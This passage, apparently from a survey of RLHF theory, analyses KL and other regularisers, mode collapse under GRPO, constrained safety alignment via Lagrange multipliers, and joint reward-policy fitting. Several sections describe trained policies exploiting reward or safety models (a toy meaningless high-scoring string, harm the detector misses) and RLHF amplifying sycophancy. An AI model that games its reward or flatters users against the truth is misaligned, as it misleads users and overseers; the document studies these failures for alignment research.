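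These penalties determine how fast rewards can grow before the best value becomes infinite. Under forward KL, moving 1% of the probability to a single response adds at most about 0.01 nats to the divergence, however rare that response is. If rewards have no upper limit, moving that 1% to responses with ever higher rewards raises the objective without limit, so the best value is infinite even when high rewards are extremely rare. Bounded rewards keep the best value finite, but with infinitely many responses there may be no policy that attains it. Suppose response n has reference probability 2^(−n) and reward 1 − 1/n. For β below 0.5, the probabilities given by the formula always sum to less than 1, and moving the remaining probability to a higher n always improves the policy.

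Reverse KL requires the finite exponential moment described earlier, while chi-squared requires only that the average of r² under the reference model be finite. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in expected reward is at most the square root of the product of the reward's variance under the reference model and the chi-squared divergence. For example, suppose a response from the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³, for every t of at least 1. The reverse-KL problem then has no solution for any β. With half the chi-squared divergence as the regulariser and β = 1, an optimal policy exists and raises the mean reward from 1.5 to 2.25.

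| Regulariser | Solution unique | Every response keeps some probability | Condition for a finite best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | yes | yes | finite average of exp(r/β) under π₀ |
| Forward KL | yes | yes | rewards bounded above |
| Half chi-squared | yes | no | finite average of r² under π₀ |
| Entropy bonus | yes | yes | finite sum of exp(r/β) over all responses |

The table assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability and, for uniqueness, that a solution exists.

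The regularisers can still give different solutions when rewards are bounded. The meaningless string D from earlier had a reference probability of one in a million, a score of 1,000 and a true value of 0. With β = 1, the best policy answers D practically every time under reverse KL and 99.9% of the time under forward KL. Under half chi-squared it answers D 0.1% of the time, and its expected true value is 1.31, the same as it would be without D.

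The chi-squared penalty restricts good rare responses as strongly as bad ones. Suppose the only correct answer to a question has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while all other answers have a reward of 0. The policy will give the correct answer half the time only if β is lowered to about 0.07 under reverse KL, or to about 0.000002 under chi-squared.

### Whether a penalty rules out collapse

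Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty preserves variety. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to write wrong reasoning steps and a second model to catch them. They prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the unique solution of the KL-regularised problem, and conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic policy. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that the solution is often nearly deterministic. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the solution at β = 0.001, a common setting, makes the higher-reward response about 10^43 times as probable as the other.

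Both are right, because a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. Juneja and colleagues use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a weight of 0.01. Their generator gets a reward of 1 for an error that fools the second model and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose the reference model gives two errors equal probability, but one always fools the second model and the other never does. With these weights, the best policy writes the first error e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times as often as the other.

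*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) states the general result for groups of similar solutions, called strategies. Under a KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence penalty, the best strategy's probability approaches one as its lead in reward grows relative to β. The lead needed to reach a given probability depends on the regulariser. Suppose the best response has a reference probability of 0.2 and every other response has a reward 1 lower. The best response reaches 99% probability when β falls to about 0.2 under half chi-squared and 0.17 under reverse KL, but under forward KL β must fall to about 0.0125.

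Forward KL keeps more of the alternatives because their probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially. But the alternatives it keeps include wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best policy under either direction of KL sometimes answers incorrectly. If the reference model is right half the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy is wrong about 0.005% of the time under reverse KL and 4.8% under forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high.

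Forward and reverse KL penalties both preserve the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded responses, so neither adds or removes variety among correct answers with the same reward. Only the entropy bonus makes equally rewarded responses equally probable.

### When training misses the optimum

Models lose some variety that the optimal policy would have kept. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most of them gave 1, which the base model also favoured. The optimal policy keeps the base model's odds, so any run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it.

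Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace such failures to how gradient ascent works. Suppose each response has its own adjustable logit and training maximises expected reward alone. The log of the ratio π(i)/π(j) then changes at the rate π(i)·a(i) − π(j)·a(j), where a(i) is the amount by which response i's reward exceeds the policy's average. If two responses have equal, above-average rewards, the more probable one therefore gains probability relative to the other.

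Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 2 and 2, starting from the usual reference probabilities. By the time A has fallen to 1%, B has 82% and C has 17%, so the odds of B against C have risen from 3:2 to nearly 5:1. This change in the odds does not improve the objective, because every split between B and C gives the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues add that the equation holds with or without KL regularisation, as long as the objective is still expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective. With any positive β, the updates stop only at the policy that keeps B and C in a 3 to 2 ratio, although the pull towards that policy is weak when β is small.

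Networks that can represent only some policies lose variety in another way. Reverse KL is usually described as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". These labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target, and they apply to restricted policies, such as the earlier model that chose its two colour words independently. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these labels don't carry over to a flexible policy, which can match the target exactly under either divergence.

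*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect with bigram policies, which choose each token by looking only at the previous one. Averaged over eight random base models, training with reverse KL at β = 0.02 produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but the outputs varied little, with an entropy of only 0.23, and the forward KL divergence from the target distribution was 5.86. The bigram policy closest to the target by forward KL had a divergence of 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs were valid.

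Huang and colleagues report a more severe failure. In two model families, accuracy rose and then suddenly dropped, even with a KL penalty. A concentrated optimum can't explain this drop on its own, since the best policy never has a lower expected reward than the reference model on the training prompts. They argue that training eliminates strategies the model still needs for other problems. To address this, they prompt the model with several solution methods for each question and balance how fast each one grows, which improved on strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points.

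### Changing the target

If the optimum itself is too narrow, better training won't help, and the objective has to change. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. When B and C tie at 2 and β = 1, C's reward becomes 2 + log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 2.41, which gives B and C the same probability. With this change, many runs in the experiment with 1 and 2 gave the two answers almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also used the method to train a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative questions. On a reward model not used in training, it scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for standard training. Most measures of variety improved, but semantic diversity stayed below that of the untrained model.

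Standard training here was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for reasoning models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Sinha and colleagues modify it by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group, so that outcomes no longer gain from being common. In theory, probabilities then become proportional to rewards, which gives (0, 1/3, 2/3) in the running example.

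In tests on grids with several equally good regions, every method had an entropy bonus. In two dimensions, GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found them all and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

The method suits some rewards better than others. Adding 1 to every reward in the example changes the target to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), although Bradley-Terry scores do not determine that constant. The method also needs outcomes to repeat within a group. If every response is different, all the frequencies are equal and the correction has no effect, so free text needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same.

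Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL and try to approximate forward KL instead. Their method, DMPO, gives each solution in a group a target probability proportional to exp(r/α). It then adds to the GRPO loss the squared difference between these targets and the policy's relative probabilities within the group. They tested it on ten kinds of hard combinatorial problem, such as routing, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. On a measure of solution quality, DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on image problems, compared with 38.4%. It also gained 2.0% on mathematical reasoning.

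These results don't establish that the direction of the divergence was the problem. Squared difference, forward KL and reverse KL are all zero only when the policy matches the target. DMPO's target keeps some probability on every solution in the group, which could explain the gains whichever measure of distance training used.

To get varied responses, Pan and colleagues maximise entropy subject to a floor on expected reward. This gives a policy proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward and λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Responses with equal reward become equally probable, but only the reward keeps the text readable.

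A second version adds a cap on the KL divergence from the reference model. Pan and colleagues define the reward floor and the divergence cap as the reward and divergence of the ordinary RLHF policy. No other policy achieves at least that reward within that divergence, so the RLHF policy is the only feasible one and entropy cannot be increased. In practice, they avoid this by setting the multipliers directly. For the values they chose, the exact solution is the RLHF policy with every probability raised to the power 5/7 and rescaled. This policy is more varied, but it has lower reward or diverges further from the reference model.

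The tests used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained for one pass through a public set of comparisons, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Both versions produced more varied answers than ordinary preference training did on every model, with no loss of quality.

### Keeping or dropping the KL term

Researchers now differ on whether to use the KL term when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and code. GRPO originally penalised distance from a fixed reference model. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes this penalty, as *BFS-PO* (2026) notes. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets β to zero, while *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty.

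The main argument for dropping the penalty is that it limits exploration. *Learning When to Think* trains a model to answer easy questions quickly, which its base model rarely does, and argues that a penalty would hinder this. The argument has some force for long solutions, because the penalty grows with length. Suppose that in a 10,000-token solution, each token is on average 0.1 nats more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The difference adds up to 1,000 nats, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is as large as the reward for a correct answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) treats this growth as a protection, because a policy that degrades its reasoning throughout a long solution is also penalised for every token. Some developers drop the penalty for a more practical reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did so because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory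 of two GPUs.

Researchers who keep the penalty mostly want stability. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials science, uses it to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and outputs that exploit the reward. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps it for mathematics and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 75.4 to 78.2, which at least shows that a model can improve with the penalty in place.

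Few experiments isolate the effect of the penalty. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene to a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, but GRPO lowered this to 15.0% with a penalty weight of β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the damage, but the model did best without reinforcement learning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that without a KL term, GRPO's error rose during training when rewards came only at the end of a task. However, that penalty measured distance from the recent policy that generated the data, so it steadied the updates without tying the model to a fixed reference. Neither result settles whether a large reasoning model with a reliable answer checker needs a reference penalty.

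It isn't always clear which penalty a project is using. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident, and the formula in *iGRPO* shows how this can happen. For each token it computes ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals the reverse KL divergence, so that is what the monitored value estimates. But training uses the formula's gradient, −(ρ − 1)·∇log π, which averages over the same samples to the gradient of the forward KL divergence.

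Without the regulariser, the solution is no longer guaranteed to be unique, because every policy that is always correct is equally good. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* argues that training on a model's own samples still favours solutions close to the starting point. The reference model can therefore still influence the result if training starts from it, even though it is no longer in the objective.

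## Adding further constraints on what people value

Regularisers limit how far a policy moves from the reference model, regardless of what its responses contain. If people want responses that are both helpful and harmless, a developer can either add scores for the two qualities into one reward, or maximise helpfulness while requiring a minimum level of harmlessness.

Helpfulness and safety often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. Labelers who must pick one overall winner have to weigh the two qualities themselves, and they weigh them differently. The paper's labelers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall judgment, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

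Separate judgments produce separate scores, which a developer could still add up with fixed weights. But a weight doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. Suppose C is harmful and should make up at most 30% of answers. With β = 1 and the usual reference probabilities, subtracting 0.96 from C's reward brings C to exactly 30%. If the reference probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the same subtraction would leave C at 58%, and the developer would have to subtract 2.14 to reach 30%. With a constraint, the developer chooses the level and computes the weight from it.

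### Floors on fitted scores

With m further scores g₁, …, g_m, each fitted to its own comparisons, the problem is

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[g_j(x, y)] ≥ b_j for every j

The averages run over prompts and over the policy's responses. A cap on a harmfulness score is a floor on its negative.

A floor of "at least zero" requires a fixed zero point, but Bradley-Terry comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. That constant doesn't matter when a policy only maximises the score, but it can change whether the policy meets the floor. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked labelers to mark each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. Their cost model, which scores harmfulness, learns from both the comparisons and the labels. Each label acts as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost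 is zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the need for a fixed zero by requiring the policy's average score to exceed the reference model's by a margin. Any constant added to the scores for a prompt then cancels out.

Dai and colleagues first require every response the policy can give to have a cost of at most zero. A language model gives every response some probability, so no setting of its weights can satisfy this requirement if even one possible response is unsafe. They therefore replace it with a much weaker limit on the average cost. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two successors with tighter requirements. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with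 high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Multipliers and the dual problem

The problem is convex in distribution space. Each floor is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the policies that meet all the floors form a convex set, which is closed and bounded if there are finitely many responses. The objective is strictly concave. Therefore, if any policy is feasible, exactly one is best.

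To find it, give each floor a multiplier λ_j ≥ 0 and add λ_j·(E[g_j] − b_j) to the objective. For fixed multipliers this is the ordinary penalised problem with reward r + Σ λ_j·g_j, so the best policy is proportional to π₀·exp((r + Σ λ_j·g_j)/β). The value it achieves is the dual function:

D(λ) = β·E_x[log(sum over y of π₀(y | x)·exp((r + Σ λ_j·(g_j − b_j))/β))]

For a feasible policy the added terms are zero or positive, so D(λ) is at least as high as the objective of every feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimise this upper bound. D is convex, and its slope in λ_j is the amount by which the current best policy exceeds floor j. If the policy falls short of a floor, the slope is negative, and raising that multiplier lowers D.

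In the running example with β = 1 and C capped at 0.3, the dual function is log(1.315 + 1.478·e^(−λ)) + 0.3λ.

| λ | π(C) | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.944 |
| 0.96 | 0.300 | 0.920 |
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 1.016 |

The dual function is lowest at λ ≈ 0.96, where C's probability equals the cap. The policy is then (0.27, 0.43, 0.30), with an expected reward of 1.03 and a divergence of 0.11. Its objective is 0.92, the same as the dual function's minimum. The ratio of A's probability to B's is the same as it was without the cap. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best objective rises as the cap is loosened, so raising the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 would raise the best objective by about 0.01.

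The duality gap is the difference between the dual's lowest value and the best feasible objective. Strict feasibility guarantees that this gap is zero and that some finite multipliers reach the dual's minimum. The best policy for those multipliers then solves the constrained problem.

Constraints can be impossible to meet together even when each can be met alone. Suppose a completeness score gives A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 2, and the developer requires an average of at least 1.4 while capping C at 30% of answers. A policy could meet the minimum average by always answering C, or the cap by never answering C. But under the cap, average completeness can't exceed 0.3·2 + 0.7·1 = 1.3, so no policy meets both constraints. Raising both multipliers together then lowers the dual function without limit. During training, the multipliers would keep growing, and the policy would break at least one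 constraint at every step.

Strict feasibility rules out the case where the completeness floor is exactly 1.3. Only one policy, (0, 0.7, 0.3), is then feasible, so it is the solution. But the exponential formula never gives A a probability of zero, so no finite multipliers produce this policy. The dual function only approaches the right value, 0.59, as the multipliers go to infinity.

Redundant constraints cause a milder problem. Suppose one team caps C at 0.3 and another requires A and B to make up at least 0.7 of the answers. These are the same requirement, so any two multipliers that add up to 0.96 give the same policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, under strict feasibility, the multipliers are unique if the constraint scores are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of them depends on the prompt alone. Here the scores for "not C" and "A or B" are equal, so their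 difference is always zero. Real scores, such as those for toxicity and offensiveness, may be nearly redundant. The fitted multipliers could then change a lot between data samples while the policy hardly changes, so a developer shouldn't read much into their individual sizes.

### What network weights change

A network can represent only some policies, and these usually don't form a convex set. As an extreme case, suppose that a network can represent only the reference model, with an objective of 0.70, and the unconstrained solution, with an objective of 1.03. Only the reference model satisfies the cap on C, so the best feasible objective is 0.70. The dual function is now the larger of 1.03 − 0.23λ and 0.70 + 0.1λ. Its lowest value is 0.80, at λ ≈ 0.99, so the duality gap is 0.10. Training produces the unconstrained solution, which breaks the cap, if λ is slightly smaller than this, and the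 reference model if λ is slightly larger.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound the gap by how well the network can represent policies in general. Let ν be a number such that for every policy, some setting of the weights comes within ν of it on every prompt, both in the sum of the absolute differences in probability and in KL divergence from the reference model. Let M be the largest absolute value of the reward or of any constraint score measured from its floor. Then

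duality gap ≤ (M + β + M·Λ)·ν

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a version of the problem with each floor raised by Mν. Demanding constraints have large multipliers, so they also allow a larger gap. For the policy that the dual method finds, the bounds on the lost objective and on the error in the constraint scores shrink in proportion to √ν, so a network that represents policies four times as accurately halves them.

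The result explains why a flexible network should behave almost as the convex theory predicts, but it would be hard to turn into a number for a real model because the worst case covers every possible policy, including ones that nobody would want. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights exceeds every floor by more than Mν. Since no constraint score exceeds its floor by more than M, this is possible only if ν is below 1.

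### Finding the multipliers in practice

Four methods differ mainly in when they adjust the multipliers.

| Method | Policy training | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | a few steps at a time | adjusted after each round of steps |
| Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* | a few steps at a time | adjusted using a prediction of the next violation |
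| Huang and colleagues | one full run | computed before training |
| Zhang and colleagues | several full runs | adjusted between runs |

Dai and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier λ in turn. The policy moves towards responses with a high reward minus λ times cost. Then λ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, for three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Ratings based on human comparisons also rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the researchers also added new comparisons in each round and, from the second round on, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

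They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none improved both qualities as much as the adjustable multiplier did. The multiplier can't have a general advantage in distribution space, because the constrained solution is also the solution for one particular fixed weight. Either the right weight lay between those they tried, or changing the weight during training helped the network learn.

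Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together can make training oscillate. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy is back within the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so the policy overshoots. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues show this with two responses that have rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model gives the first one 30% of the time, the cap on it is also 30%, and β = 0.05. The solution is the reference model, with a multiplier of 1. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, standard updates never settle. Smaller steps can settle because the KL penalty damps the swings. In a linear approximation near the solution, the same updates spiral inwards if the multiplier's step is below about 0.24.

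Li and colleagues' remedy is an optimistic update, which adjusts the multiplier according to where the violation is heading. In the language-model version, the multiplier responds to twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the corrected signal is zero, so the multiplier stops rising before the policy reaches the limit. They prove that in distribution space the final policy converges to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. This result is useful because developers deploy the final policy, and the standard guarantee covers only the average of the policies visited during training. With a network, the final policy gets only within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on the errors in the updates.

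Li and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set with about 30,000 pairs of responses that people compared separately for helpfulness and safety. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, while the standard version became less safe. This experiment didn't test whether optimism still helps when the step sizes are well chosen.

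#### Solving for the multipliers first

Huang and colleagues avoid the oscillation by using the formula for D, which involves only the reference model. They sample 128 responses from this model to each of 1,000 prompts, score them, and minimise D on these samples. This is a small convex problem with one unknown per constraint, and the same samples can be reused for other floors and values of β. They then train the policy in a single ordinary run with the reward r + Σ λ_j·g_j. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with required safety improvements between −1.4 and 5.4 points, the trained models improved by about as much as predicted.

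The multipliers are right for the ideal policy, but the network may not reach that policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with the multiplier that Huang's method gives, train the network, measure how safe it has become, adjust the multiplier and repeat. They compared the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows each method's improvements over the reference model, in points on the cost and reward models released with Safe RLHF.

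| Required safety improvement | Safety, multipliers first | Safety, repeated | Helpfulness, multipliers first | Helpfulness, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The repeated method met six of the seven floors, while the other method met two, and it was more helpful every time. It took about 5.5 hours per model, about 170 minutes longer than the other method. GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, also tended to prefer the repeated method's answers on both qualities at most floors. The published version of Zhang and colleagues' paper adds experiments on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

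It is less clear that the adjusted multipliers produced the gain. In the run with a floor of 9, the safety improvement rose from 5.38 after the first iteration to 11.30 after the second. The multiplier started at 0.823, and with the step size used, a shortfall of 3.6 points changes it by only about 0.002, so the second pass of training must have contributed far more than the new multiplier. The other method's poor results are also puzzling. It fell 2 to 3 points short of floors between 3 and 5, but Huang and colleagues had found good agreement in that range with the same reference model, scoring models and data set. Differences in how the two teams trained the policy may matter as much as how they chose the multipliers.

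### Sycophancy and the mix of perspectives

Two works from 2026 apply constraints to qualities other than safety. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. On these prompts, the responses picked from the reference model by best-of-N sampling became more sycophantic as N grew, while on the other prompts they became less so.

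Shapira and colleagues propose that, on prompts that convey a false belief, a trained policy should agree with the user no more often than the reference model does. Among the policies that satisfy this, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution, which is the same as maximising the usual penalised objective under the constraint. The solution is unique, and its multiplier has a formula:

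λ = β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over the others. If C is the only response that agrees with the user's mistake and β = 1, then m₁ = 7.39, m₀ = 1.64 and λ = 1.50. The policy becomes (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), which returns C to its reference probability.

This constraint stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy the reference model already had. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. The correction needs a model that detects agreement, and they warn that this detector will be noisy and that a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Agreement can be implicit, for instance when an answer leaves out certain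 facts.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* proposes constraining the mix of perspectives in a model's answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree. In the paper's experiments, models trained towards one side of such questions soon took that side almost every time. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. The proposed method maximises the usual RLHF objective while keeping the shares of the perspectives within a given KL divergence of a target mix.

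This constraint isn't linear in the policy's probabilities, but it is convex, so the solution is still unique. It changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the relative probabilities of responses within a perspective unchanged. If κ is the constraint's multiplier, each perspective's new share is proportional to (RLHF share)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = κ/(κ + β). Suppose A expresses one perspective and B and C express the other. With β = 1, the RLHF solution gives the two perspectives shares of 18% and 82%. With a target of 50% each and κ = 1, the shares become 32% and 68%, and the policy is (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). As with a KL cap of zero, no finite multiplier matches the target exactly.

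In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a practical version of the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target. A language model judged which stance each answer took, so this constraint also depends on an imperfect measurement.

### When the constraint's score is wrong

In any solution to the constrained problem, the fitted score meets the floor on average. Huang and colleagues prove that if the fitted scores are close to the true ones, the true safety score misses its floor by at most an amount proportional to the safety model's error, and the objective worsens in proportion to the reward model's error. The proof assumes that the truly best policy also meets the floors according to the fitted scores. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference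 Learning*, object that this assumption is hard to verify in practice.

The theorem also measures error on responses drawn from the reference model, but the trained policy gives different ones. Suppose that string D from the discussion of over-optimisation has a score of 5 and a reference probability of 0.001, taken from C's probability. Suppose also that C and D are both harmful, but the safety model detects only C. Its root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the reference model is about 0.045, which looks excellent. With β = 1 and measured harm capped at 30%, the best policy gives D 7% of the time, so the true rate of harm is 37%. With β = 0.5, it gives D 62% of the time, and the true rate is 92%. The multiplier is then only about 0.01, so the constraint appears to lower the objective very little.

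Ordinary noise in the safety model's scores also weakens a floor. Suppose the true safety score and the safety model's error are normally distributed with equal variance, and are independent of each other and of the reward. As with a noisy proxy reward, only half of the measured improvement is real, so a floor of 6 points above the reference model gives a true improvement of 3 points. A developer who knew the size of the errors could raise the floor to compensate. A higher floor wouldn't help with D, which the safety model scores as fully safe.

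Safety models make many errors in practice. The cost models of Dai and colleagues ranked about 75% of response pairs correctly and, after the first round, correctly classified about 85% of responses as safe or unsafe. Their figure of 2.45% harmful responses is stronger evidence than an average cost from these models would be, because people labelled the trained model's own answers.

Wei and colleagues calculate how much errors in learning preferences worsen the final policy's objective and cause it to violate constraints. With a fixed data set, such guarantees depend on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the responses that the policy will give. Their online variants remove this dependence by collecting new comparisons during training and rewarding the policy for trying responses about which the data provide little information. In the example, labelers would then see D before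 the policy came to rely on it.

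## Fitting both models in one nested problem

In the methods so far, developers fit the scores first and then hold them fixed while they train a policy. Demonstrations affect the result only through the reference model. The nested problem introduced at the start lets them shape the scores too. Li and colleagues call it Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF):

maximise over r: w·E_D[log π_r(y | x)] + E_P[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))], where π_r maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

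A good set of scores must predict people's choices and produce a policy that makes the demonstrations probable. If w = 0, the outer objective no longer depends on the policy, and the problem reduces to standard RLHF. Demonstrations can still affect the policy through π₀.

### Why the inner problem needs a single solution

The outer objective depends on which policy the scores produce. If two policies tie in the inner problem but give the demonstrations different probabilities, the outer objective has two values for the same scores, so it is not a function of the scores and maximising it has no clear meaning.

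Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B, and that eight of ten demonstrations are A and two are B. Let d be A's score minus B's, and ignore the KL term. If d is positive, the best policy always answers A, so the two demonstrations of B have probability zero and the log-likelihood is minus infinity. If d is negative, the best policy always answers B, and the log-likelihood is again minus infinity because the demonstrations of A have probability zero. If d = 0, every split of probability between A and B is optimal, and the log-likelihood can be anything from minus infinity up to −5.00, which the 80–20 split achieves.

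There are two standard ways to settle such ties. The optimistic reading uses the tied policy that is best for the outer objective. Here it leads to d = 0 and the 80–20 split whatever the comparisons were, even if B won all of them, because only equal scores give the objective a finite value. The pessimistic reading uses the tied policy that is worst for the outer objective, which makes the objective minus infinity for every d.

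On the pessimistic reading, the outer objective can also approach a finite best value that no choice of scores reaches. Suppose it measures the fit to demonstrations by subtracting ten times the squared difference between π(A) and 0.8, and B won three comparisons out of four. This penalty is 0.4 for any positive d, 6.4 for any negative d, and up to 6.4 for d = 0, depending on the split. On the pessimistic reading, the objective keeps improving as a positive d shrinks towards zero, but d = 0 itself incurs the full 6.4 penalty, so no choice of scores is optimal. On the optimistic reading, d = 0 is optimal.

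A KL term with positive β removes the ties, because the inner problem then has exactly one solution as long as Z is finite. That solution changes smoothly with the scores, though it changes quickly when β is small.

A unique inner solution doesn't guarantee a unique outer one. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and a free score for each, however, the outer objective is concave, because the log-probability of a demonstration is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z and log Z is convex in the scores. If w is positive and there is at least one demonstration, the only flat direction is adding the same constant to every score. A finite best fit exists exactly when Ford's condition holds after counting each demonstration as a win over every other response, so demonstrations can supply upsets that the comparisons lack.

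### Two responses, fitted in sequence and together

Suppose β = 1, the demonstrations are again 8 to 2 for A, and the comparisons are 3 to 1 for B. We sum the log-likelihoods over observations, which is the same as setting w = 10/4 in the averaged objective.

When the two stages run in sequence, supervised fine-tuning gives A a reference probability of 0.8 and B a reference probability of 0.2. The comparisons then give B a lead of log 3, which multiplies its odds by three. The final odds of A to B are 0.8 to 0.6, so A has probability 0.57.

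For the joint fit, Li and colleagues use a uniform reference model in their worked examples. The probability p that the policy answers A is then σ(d), which is also the probability that people prefer A to B. Each demonstration and each comparison therefore acts as one vote, and the objective is

8·log p + 2·log(1 − p) + log p + 3·log(1 − p) = 9·log p + 5·log(1 − p)

It has a single maximum at p = 9/14 ≈ 0.64.

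If B wins all four comparisons, the reward model has no finite best fit. During the sequential fit, B's lead grows without limit and the probability of A goes to zero, even though eight of the ten demonstrations contain A. In the joint fit, A still has eight of the fourteen votes, which gives it a probability of 0.57.

| Comparisons | A's probability, in sequence | Together, uniform reference | Together, fine-tuned reference |
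|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 4 to 0 for B | tends to 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The last column uses reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the joint fit as well. This is closer to practice, where training starts from a fine-tuned model, but it counts the demonstrations twice, once in the reference model and once in the outer objective. Li and colleagues also give a version in which people choose between two responses in proportion to the policy's probabilities. The reference model then cancels out of this example, and the answers are again 0.64 and 0.57.

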